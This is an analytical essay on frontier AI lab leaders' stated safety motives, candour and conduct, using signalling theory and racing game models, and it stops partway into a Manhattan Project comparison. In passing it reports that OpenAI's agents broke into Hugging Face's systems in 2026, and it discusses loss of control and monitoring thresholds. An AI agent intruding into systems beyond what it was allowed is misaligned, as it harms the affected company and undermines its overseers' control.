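# Frontier AI lab leaders: stated motives, candour and conduct

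## The leaders, their promises and how conduct can reveal motive

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies do most of that work. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, Elon Musk controls xAI, Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, and Demis Hassabis founded Google DeepMind and led it until August 2026. Several of them say that the technology is dangerous, so careful people should build it before careless people do. Biographers, journalists, litigants, former employees and critics have tested that claim, mostly by comparing what the leaders did with what they said.

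The companies usually aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though each defines it a little differently. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at the same work. Many of the companies' promises about developing such AI safely are voluntary commitments, made publicly but not enforced by law. The most detailed are safety frameworks, in which a company publishes its rules for testing its models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy.

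### The five leaders

Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Altman has led it since 2019, and by November 2026 it was valued at $1.25 trillion, according to HotNews.ro's *Confesiunea rară a lui Sam Altman*. The company released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made it famous, on 30 November 2022. Its board dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned within days.

Amodei worked at OpenAI before he left to start Anthropic, around the beginning of 2021, with six former colleagues: his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record. The seven founders together kept 50.1% of the votes, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) sets out, and a separate body, the Long-Term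 Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. Outside shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders, which leaves Amodei less room to blame investors if the company breaks a promise. (He still has bills to pay. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing.)

Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in 2014. On 5 August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, and also became chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the laboratory day to day, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (Bonk, 2026). Google DeepMind's conduct since the change is weaker evidence about Hassabis than its earlier conduct.

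Musk founded xAI in 2023, years after leaving OpenAI. His rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, now owns it. He sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit he helped found. Altman replied that Musk wanted to hobble a competitor, and the jury found only that Musk had sued too late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*.

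Zuckerberg started Facebook in 2004 and still controls the company, which he renamed Meta in 2021. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, Meta was a large and profitable business long before it built frontier models.

### Motive, candour and commitment-keeping

Calling an AI leader "honest" can be a claim about their motives, their candour or whether their company keeps its commitments. A motive is the reason a person acts, which others can only infer. Candour means telling people what they need to know, not just avoiding falsehoods. Outsiders can often check whether the company did what it promised.

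Whether a leader keeps his promises is often a poor guide to his motives. Suppose a leader who fears a catastrophe promises to stop training new models if his safeguards fall behind. Two years later they have fallen behind, but a less careful rival has caught up, and he keeps training because he thinks stopping would just give the rival the lead. He breaks his promise out of the same fear that led him to make it. Now suppose a leader who cares only about market share promises to publish safety tests for every model. He publishes every one because his corporate customers insist on seeing them, so an observer couldn't tell from his perfect record whether he worries about the risks.

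A sincere leader can still lack candour. He might keep an accident from his board because he expects the board to panic and halt work he believes is good. A leader can also be candid about a motive that others dislike, for example by saying openly that he is in it for the money.

A company's candour can be disputed even when nobody accuses it of lying, as happened with Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026, the document a company must file before it sells shares. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that the company told investors AI could lead to new bioweapons and could evolve beyond human understanding and control. The list of risks ran to about 94 pages. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the company was still playing down the danger "quite a lot", along with its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.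 His complaint is about emphasis, because a prospectus can be accurate and still not show investors how worried the founders are.

Amodei was blunter on the day the shares began trading. He spoke of the possible loss of control over powerful systems, said that the hardest safety work lay ahead, and pledged that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its models were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in a message reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic would not slow down alone. The pledge and the prospectus may be compatible, since holding back one unsafe model is different from slowing the whole field. But an outsider would struggle to tell whether Amodei had broken the pledge, because it sets no threshold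 and names no outside judge.

Eleven days later, OpenAI made a duller promise that is much easier to check. In an essay described in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), it said it would publish its progress over time in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which the company regards as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Anyone can see whether those figures appear. In the same essay, OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control of the future. That is a much larger assurance, and no one can check it until OpenAI faces the choice, and perhaps not even then.

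### How an act bears on a motive

Nobody can observe a motive, so the practical method is to compare how likely an act would be if the leader had his stated motive with how likely it would be if he had a different one. An act that is about equally likely either way is almost no evidence of his motive.

Call a leader "sincere" if he would give up money or position to make AI safer. Call him an "opportunist" if he talks about safety because the talk brings customers, recruits or friendly regulators. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, then gives:

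odds of sincerity after the act = odds before the act × (chance that a sincere leader would do it ÷ chance that an opportunist would do it)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. The example below is illustrative, and all its percentages are invented.

An observer might start with a 50% probability that a leader is sincere, then hear the leader give a speech about the dangers of AI. If 95% of sincere leaders and 90% of opportunists would give such a speech, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, and the probability of sincerity rises to about 51%.

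Suppose instead that he cancels a finished product and gives safety as the reason. Say 30% of sincere leaders and 5% of opportunists would do this. The ratio is now 6, so even odds become six to one, and the probability that he is sincere rises from 50% to about 86%.

Now suppose the product might also have got the company sued. If fear of liability raises the share of opportunists who would cancel from 5% to 20%, the ratio drops to 1.5 and the probability reaches only 60%. The leader still cancelled the product and gave up the same revenue, but a selfish motive now explains that choice better. The worry about liability is realistic in this industry. Anthropic told investors that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be so large that it could not insure against them, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

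If he releases the product instead, the probability that he is sincere falls only to about 42%, because on the original figures 70% of sincere leaders and 95% of opportunists would have done the same. A sincere leader might release it partly because of the racing argument, which holds that someone will build dangerous AI anyway, so careful developers should be at the front. Someone who believes this has a reason to ship, hire and raise money, and so does someone who merely wants to win. The two behave alike most of the time, so the useful evidence comes from the unusual occasions when safety and competitive advantage call for different actions.

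Readers can also agree on every fact about the case and still disagree about whether the leader is sincere, because they started with different estimates. With the original 30% and 5%, someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that he is sincere should move to 60% after the cancellation, while someone who starts at 80% should move to 96%.

Repeated safety speeches add almost no evidence after the first, because an opportunist who would give one would happily give ten. Multiplying the ratios for ten speeches as if they were independent would wrongly raise the probability from 50% to about 63%. The two types are also a crude simplification. A real leader can want safety, fame and money at once, in proportions that shift as his company grows and that he may not know himself.

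### Cheap talk

Economists call the speech in the example cheap talk, which means a message that has no direct effect on anybody's payoff. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a message can convey. In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not. The receiver hears the sender's message and then takes an action that affects them both. The sender in effect reveals only the range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the message is more informative the closer the sender's preferences are to the receiver's.

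*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives a simple example. An employer has a demanding job and an easy one, and Sally, who is applying, knows how able she is. If she would be miserable in a job that does not suit her, she tells the truth and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability because it pays better, the employer learns nothing when she says "my ability is high", since she would say it either way.

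An AI leader who wants the public to think he is careful, whether or not he is, is in the same position as Sally in that last case. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down when safeguards cannot keep up. Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier". Musk posted "Dario is right", and Hassabis said that the essay pointed towards the "right path forward", as Business Standard reports. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman also said that month that safety, not business pressure, must decide how fast OpenAI moves. Amodei made almost the same pledge in November. The agreement may help bring about common rules, but it is only about as useful for telling which of the four is sincere as the speech in the example.

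Farrell and Rabin argue, though, that cheap talk can be informative. They advise, roughly, starting with what the words ordinarily mean and then asking why the speaker would want people to believe them. An opportunistic leader would usually prefer not to describe a serious flaw in his own product or ask for a rule that would hurt his company more than its rivals.

### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that is informative because its cost would probably deter someone without the claimed motive. The idea comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which examines how an employer can identify productive workers before hiring them. In his example, each worker in one group produces 1 and each worker in another produces 2. An amount *y* of education costs a worker in the first group *y* and a worker in the second group half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\**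 of education and 1 to everyone else.

A less productive worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − *y\**, which is less than the 1 he would get without it if *y\** is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − *y\**/2, which is more than 1 if *y\** is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though the education in this example makes nobody more productive. If the education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer could not use it to tell them apart.

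An act is a costly signal only if its cost, however large, differs between the people one is trying to tell apart. A two-month delay might lose a sincere company and an opportunist one the same revenue. But Spence counts psychic costs as well as money, and a leader who believes that a product could do great harm bears a psychic cost if he releases it. Holding it back therefore has a lower net cost for him than for a leader without that belief. Spence also observes that a worker need not think of himself as signalling. A quiet cancellation can be as informative as an announced one, and probably more so, since it wins no praise.

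Spence's job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for telling the truth, so employers rely instead on their education, which takes time and money to acquire. AI leaders, by contrast, make promises to the same staff, customers and officials year after year, and breaking one promise can make the next harder to believe. Their promises are therefore a little more credible than the simplest model implies, provided that somebody tracks whether they keep them.

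OpenAI's pause of September 2026 is a plausible example of a costly signal. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to do safety and security work, and says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But that is OpenAI's own account, and two months before the pause its agents had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After such a breach, an opportunist worried about lawsuits and regulators might well have paused too.

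### Kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

| Kind of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Speeches, essays and interviews | Opportunists would say much the same |
| Comparison with the Manhattan Project | A wartime government programme differs from competing companies |
| Biographies and magazine investigations | Sources choose whether to talk, and some have grudges or debts |
| Sworn testimony and court exhibits | Each side selects what helps it, and the verdict may turn on something else |
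| Resignations and open letters | People who leave may differ from those who stay, and exit agreements can keep them quiet |
| Scorecards | Graders can more easily count published policies than check whether a company follows them |
| Promises followed to their outcome | The outcome rarely reveals why the company kept or broke the promise |
| Lobbying, spending and shareholdings | Sincere and selfish leaders can want the same law |
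| Incident reports and pauses | The company decides what to disclose and estimates its own costs |
| Investor filings | Companies write them with liability in mind, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's understates the danger |

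## What the leaders say about why they build, and whether they mean it

Speeches are weak evidence of motive, but an early date can make them stronger. A post-doctoral biophysicist who gives a warning seven years before he starts a company can't be doing so to promote that company.

### What they have said since 2013

On 27 October 2013 Amodei, then a post-doc in biophysics at Stanford, joined a strategy discussion with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how advanced AI could go catastrophically wrong. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* reports that Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, opened by saying that he, Amodei and another guest often told each other that MIRI's strategy was bad. So Amodei was interested in AI risk before he joined the AI field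 in 2014, though his attendance doesn't show that he was as frightened of it as his hosts were.

Altman wrote two blog posts about machine intelligence in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI. He called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He asked governments to regulate it by monitoring progress and requiring safeguards for advanced projects, but did not say how advanced a project would have to be. Within months, he emailed Musk about a "Manhattan Project" for AI.

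In July 2017 Amodei, by then an OpenAI employee, told the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he mainly worked on safety. He feared that companies racing to be first would neglect safety, and he wanted them to cooperate. Asked whether later entrants would cooperate too, he said, "My hope is that we can," as quoted in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026).

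OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI left the terms to case-by-case agreements and named nobody to judge whether a rival shared its values. In a later statement, *Our principles*, OpenAI says it expects "periods" when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. It does not say there what would start such a period.

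In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that it needed to build frontier models because some safety problems appear only in the most capable models and can't be studied without them. It said that if safety turned out to be close to impossible, it would sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could act, but it set no clear test for recognising this.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis wrote that he had spent his life on AGI because he believed it would be among the most beneficial technologies ever, if built responsibly. He wants the United States to set up a standards body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls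 for global standards body for frontier AI*. Later they might have to pass review before selling in the American market. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers mounted, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Nate Soares of MIRI complained that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once a model proved dangerous. The power to coordinate a slowdown partly answers that. Soares also objected to the bland phrase "experts disagree", because some experts put the chance of total catastrophe at about 5% and others at 50% or more. Mowshowitz quotes Soares in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* and agrees that Hassabis avoids naming the worst risks. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out that foreign companies have no obvious reason to submit to an American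 body, apart from access to the American market.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave a personal reason for building AI. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also argued that holding back deprives people of those benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building too fast is reckless. He called for a slower pace because AI is playing a growing part in building the next AI (recursive self-improvement) and because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to employees', that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting such evaluators.

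He did not say how much slower. According to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, none of the companies backing the plan had named a model that it would delay.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed five principles for a law, including compulsory testing and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Under such a law, the government could block a model's release, training or internal use, according to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, according to Reuters, cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

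In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) found the amount almost too feeble for words. He had compared Amodei's first plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when the driver should stop. After reading the sequel, he changed the 50 to 85.

A few hours later, OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman argue that AI should maximise "human empowerment". They treat this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. They want to limit how far superintelligence outstrips people, though that limit could rise over time, and they want companies to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether developers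 can still monitor the model. They name no ceiling, enforcer or penalty. In his own post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and admitted that it was "not a natural position" for him to be excited about.

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, which is also a less reliable measure than it first appears. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories would struggle to compare their figures and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own figures, but outsiders can't check them because they come from its internal code.

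Musk has warned about extinction for more than a decade. When he launched xAI in 2023, he said a maximally curious AI would be safe because it would find people interesting. Business Standard reports that in 2026 he suggested competitors review one another's models before release. Zuckerberg never claimed to be building something that might kill everyone. When an interviewer asked him in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". In 2024 he said only that nothing the field would build in the next year came close to posing such a risk. The journalist Garrison Lovely collected both remarks in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*

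### The racing argument

Amodei, and at times Altman, justify building dangerous technology with some version of the racing argument. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI soon, even if one company abstains.
2. The danger depends on how carefully the builders work.
3. This company is more careful than whoever would take its place.
4. By being at or near the front, the company lowers the risk by more than it raises it by speeding everyone up.

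Amodei called the passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable" in a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and in November he wrote that a stop or pause was both infeasible and undesirable. Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. They may well be right that somebody will build it eventually, but it is less certain that this will happen soon. Very few organisations could match what Anthropic has committed to spending on computing, and if the two or three biggest spenders stopped, it would probably take longer.

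The prediction that others will go ahead regardless is partly self-fulfilling, since it gives each company that believes it a reason to continue. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz faults Amodei for this reasoning, saying that he in effect affirms his commitment to racing because others will race anyway.

China is the harder case, because an agreement among American companies would not bind it. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) reports that Altman made the argument about states in 2024, when he wrote that the world had to choose between "democratic" and "authoritarian" AI. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports limits on selling advanced chips to China. But the better those limits work, the more time American companies have to slow down, so a leader who trusts the limits can't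 also use China as a reason to build quickly at home.

It is easy to believe that a developer's care matters for misuse, because the developer decides what safeguards stop a customer from planning a cyberattack and how hard to test them. Amodei extends the claim to loss of control, rejecting the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Here the disagreement that Soares complained about matters a great deal. Having a careful builder in front helps a lot if it faces a 5% chance of catastrophe and a careless one faces 30%. If the figures are 50% and 55%, it achieves little, and the effort would be better spent on stopping both.

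Outsiders should trust founders least when they claim to be the most careful, because nearly every founder claims this. Altman and Musk started OpenAI partly because they distrusted Google with AGI. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to start a company more focused on safety, and Musk later started xAI as an alternative to both. At most one of these companies can be the most careful. Several could still be more careful than the developers that would otherwise take their place, but each new company also added a competitor to the race.

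The last premise involves a trade-off, which I illustrate with invented numbers because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if a careless company leads and 10% if a careful one does. If a careful company joins a race among careless ones and has a 30% chance of leading, the overall risk falls from 20% to 17%. But its entry also hurries its rivals, which adds some risk whoever leads. The company was right to join if the added risk is less than 3 percentage points, but if it is more, the company made things worse despite its good intentions.

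Amodei says Anthropic lowers the risk by encouraging other companies to copy its responsible practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits choose the company for that reason, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, and recruits and rival companies could confirm it. For now the evidence is mostly his word, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. He also concedes that a leading company has more influence on others, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

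### A two-company game

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers are the leaders' ratings of each outcome, with the rating from A's leader first. *T* is a leader's rating of the outcome where their company races and the other slows down.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, *T* |
| **A races** | *T*, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *T* be 3. If A's leader expects B to slow, slowing gives him 4 and racing gives him 3, so he slows. If he expects B to race, slowing gives him 0 and racing gives him 1, so he races. Both companies slowing is therefore stable, and so is both racing. If he thinks B will slow with probability *q*, slowing is worth 4*q* to him on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. He should slow whenever *q* is above one half. This race therefore stops if each leader trusts the other enough to slow, and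 anything that lets each company see what the other is doing helps build that trust.

Now let *T* be 5. Racing is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, which is 1 more than the 4*q* from slowing, whatever *q* is. Even a leader who is certain that B will slow does better by racing. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 4. Trust and verification are no longer enough, so somebody has to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would make slowing better whatever B did.

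Playing many rounds can also sustain cooperation, if each company would respond to a betrayal by racing in every later round. A leader who betrays gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 4 each time. With these numbers, cooperating is worthwhile as long as each round has at least a 25% chance of being followed by another. That condition is easy to meet unless a single lead decides the whole race. Recursive self-improvement might make a lead decisive, because the company in front could use its better AI to pull further ahead. It raises *T*, the payoff from betrayal, and makes a next round less likely. A compulsory wait before a company may use a new model to build the next one has the opposite effects, though 14 days would probably lower *T* very little.

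The leaders' proposals fit different versions of the game. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Evaluators inside each company might solve this problem of trust if *T* is 3. Amodei also wants a law, because it would cover companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*). He needs one only if some company would race even when it could see that the others had slowed.

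None of this requires greed, because the numbers can measure how good each leader thinks the outcome is for humanity. A leader who thinks he is the most careful developer will put a high value on being alone in front, and a very low one on a careless rival getting there. Two sincere leaders who each believe this about themselves can both have *T* at 5 and race to an outcome that both consider bad. So racing alone is weak evidence of whether a leader means what he says. Refusing to slow when he could verify that his rivals had slowed, and a penalty deterred them from cheating, would be evidence against his sincerity.

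Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out a fuller version in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team wins, and the less safety it kept, the more likely a disaster is. No team wants a disaster, but each has a reason to give up some safety to win. They found that adding teams can increase the danger, which counts against founding another company, even a careful one. The danger can also rise when teams know more about one another's capabilities, since a team that knows it is only slightly behind may give up safety to catch up. On that model, OpenAI's published perplexity figures could do harm by showing rivals how close they are. Evaluators' reports on a company's safety practices would give its rivals more useful information.

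### Warnings as advertising

Critics who think the warnings are insincere give different accounts of what they are for. One is that they advertise the product. Adam Kinzinger, in *AI Could Be Dangerous*, argues that when Altman predicts AI will wipe out huge amounts of human work, he is also telling every investor that they can't afford to miss it. Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, declines to call the events of September staged. He does find it convenient that a viral resignation from Anthropic led within days to Amodei's essay, and that Altman and Musk agreed within a day. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares at the time. When Amodei announced the 14-day wait in November, the shares rose about 8% in early trading, so the promise of restraint doesn't seem to have scared investors. (One morning's price can have many causes.)

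Lovely replied to this charge in late 2024 by looking at what the heads of the other big technology companies had said. If talk of extinction sold AI, they should have been the keenest to spread it. Nearly all of them dismissed the risk or avoided the subject. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was "not at all worried" about AGI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose market value had grown roughly eightfold in two years, compared AI to a microwave oven. Lovely found that Musk was the only current head of such a company who had explicitly called AI a threat to human existence.

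His survey makes it unlikely that predicting doom is the industry's standard sales technique. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, because a young laboratory that needs billions before it earns much may gain more from a story about world-changing power than Microsoft, which already has customers for everything it makes. But alarm can also hurt the industry. Kinzinger himself traces much of the public backlash against data centres to two years of frightening predictions. And if danger sold shares, Anthropic would have had reason to emphasise it in its prospectus, but Mowshowitz judged that the company played it down there.

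### Distraction from present harms

Some critics say that talk of superintelligence distracts from the harm AI already does. Karolis Kaciulis, an engineer at the cybersecurity company Surfshark, told TechRadar that the threat to humanity is "fictional" and that warning about it can be a "marketing move" that hides automated scams and intimidation. TechRadar adds deepfake fraud, privacy problems and the environmental impact of data centres to the list. The criticism is strongest if lawmakers have limited time, because a week spent on hypothetical extinction has little effect on the companies and takes time from work on fraud, which might produce a rule that restricts them now.

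Alexander answers that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. He also points to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. The third, Yann LeCun, isn't worried and runs his own AI company.

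The survey is good evidence that companies did not invent the fear, but a company could still use a real fear to distract from other harms. The risks leaders choose to discuss are a better test of whether they are doing this, and Amodei's choices don't fit that account well. His list includes cyberattacks and economic disruption. In a policy framework published before Anthropic went public, he also called for protecting workers against displacement and limiting AI in domestic surveillance, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God*, which is otherwise scathing about him. However, he says much less about data centres' use of power and water.

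### Regulatory capture

The most serious charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to benefit themselves. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them", and called it "a bit of a Trojan horse". Most industries resist regulation, so when an industry's largest firms ask for it, a politician has good reason to suspect that they expect to help write the rules and can afford to comply with them.

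David Sacks, a technology investor and formerly the White House's AI adviser, has made the case at greater length. He accepts that loss of control and mass unemployment are "legitimate things to worry about", but says the companies hype them beyond the evidence. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked the FINRA-style body that Hassabis had proposed, which he said Amodei was also behind. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and said that models would wait in line for approval and China would win. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects his remarks.

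The American Conservative also argues that heavy rules fall hardest on newcomers, who can't spread the cost over billions in revenue, and that the evaluators may be too close to the companies they check. METR, a research group that Amodei gave as an example of an embedded evaluator, says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine reports that some of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Karnofsky co-founded, and that Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. None of this shows that either organisation would distort its findings. But evaluators can only build trust between rivals if the rivals believe them, so these ties matter even if Amodei is sincere.

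Hassabis's plan exempts startups and universities whose models are not at the frontier. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* argues that this sidesteps the accusation that such rules protect incumbents, but it does so only partly. A small company would be exempt until its models became good enough to threaten the leaders, and would then have to obey the rules. That may be the right place to draw the line if danger comes from capability, but an incumbent would also want it there.

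The New Republic's climate reporter makes almost the opposite complaint from the left. She compares Amodei with the oil companies that endorsed a global climate agreement in 2015 and supported a carbon tax that nobody had a practical way to introduce, while lobbying against actual laws they disliked. In her view, a company can safely ask for strict regulation if it doubts that any will pass. Unlike Sacks, who fears that Amodei will get his law, she doubts that he will. Both readings predict that a company will support regulation in general more readily than particular bills that would burden it, so its conduct over particular bills is better evidence of its sincerity than its essays are.

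### What early statements can and cannot show

Alexander's strongest reply to all these charges is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to enrich. Amodei was discussing AI risk in 2013, when he had no job in technology. In 2017 he was worrying about an arms race between laboratories and looking for ways to make them cooperate, much as he does now. Altman also asked for regulation in his 2015 posts, before OpenAI existed to benefit from it. Alexander also argues that the warnings would be "incredibly dumb" as corporate plots.

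The early record is hard to reconcile with the idea that Amodei invented the danger to sell Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, or to keep competitors out of its market, because he would have needed to foresee in 2013 that he would one day run an AI company. But Alexander's evidence is about what Amodei believed, and people can keep a belief after they become unwilling to act on it. In 2013 Amodei didn't have shares, thousands of employees, or customers who would leave if he delayed a model. Someone may still think that AI could kill everyone and yet decide, each time the choice comes up, that this particular delay isn't worthwhile. Altman seems aware of something like this danger. In September 2026 he named the concentration of power in a single person or company as one of two ways AI could go very badly, The Free Press Journal reports.

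The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* grants that most people who warn about AI risk believe what they say. It objects that they also believe only they can be trusted with the technology, and that they would shut out open-source developers and smaller companies. Their sincerity doesn't answer that objection and might make the problem worse.

### Self-deception

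A leader can also deceive himself. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people do this because it makes them better at deceiving others. In *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011), he and the psychologist William von Hippel argued that someone who believes his own story gives off fewer signs of lying and has less to keep track of. Schwardmann and van der Weele tested the idea in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). Volunteers took a difficult test, and the experimenters told half of them that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well. That half privately became more overconfident than the rest. The experimenters also shifted people's confidence with imperfect feedback, and those whose confidence rose became more persuasive.

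Neither work is about AI companies, and running a company is very different from taking part in a laboratory experiment. But a founder spends years persuading investors, recruits and officials that his company is the careful one, and the experiment suggests he would come to overrate that sort of claim. The racing argument depends on the claim being true. He could sincerely fear AI and still come to overestimate how careful he is.

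Amodei's change of mind about slowing down shows how hard it is to detect self-deception. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, and he asked for a slower pace in 2026, when it was at or near the front. A critic will notice that each view suited the company. But Amodei also gives a reason that anyone can assess. He says the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, and that those of 2026 are strong enough. A leader who was deceiving himself could give that reason and believe it, just as an honest one could.

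In November he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Self-deception would distort that belief, so the promise is worth more if an outsider with nothing to gain from the answer helps decide whether the condition has been met.

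## The Manhattan Project comparison

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, with British and Canadian help. AI leaders, their biographers and some officials compare AI development to it. The project is useful for judging motives because many of its scientists gave the same reason for building the bomb, that Germany might build one first. That reason disappeared while they were still working, and several of them described what they did next.

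### Who makes the comparison

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator (YC), emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he asked whether YC should "start a Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied the same evening, "Probably worth a conversation". The exchange became public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it.

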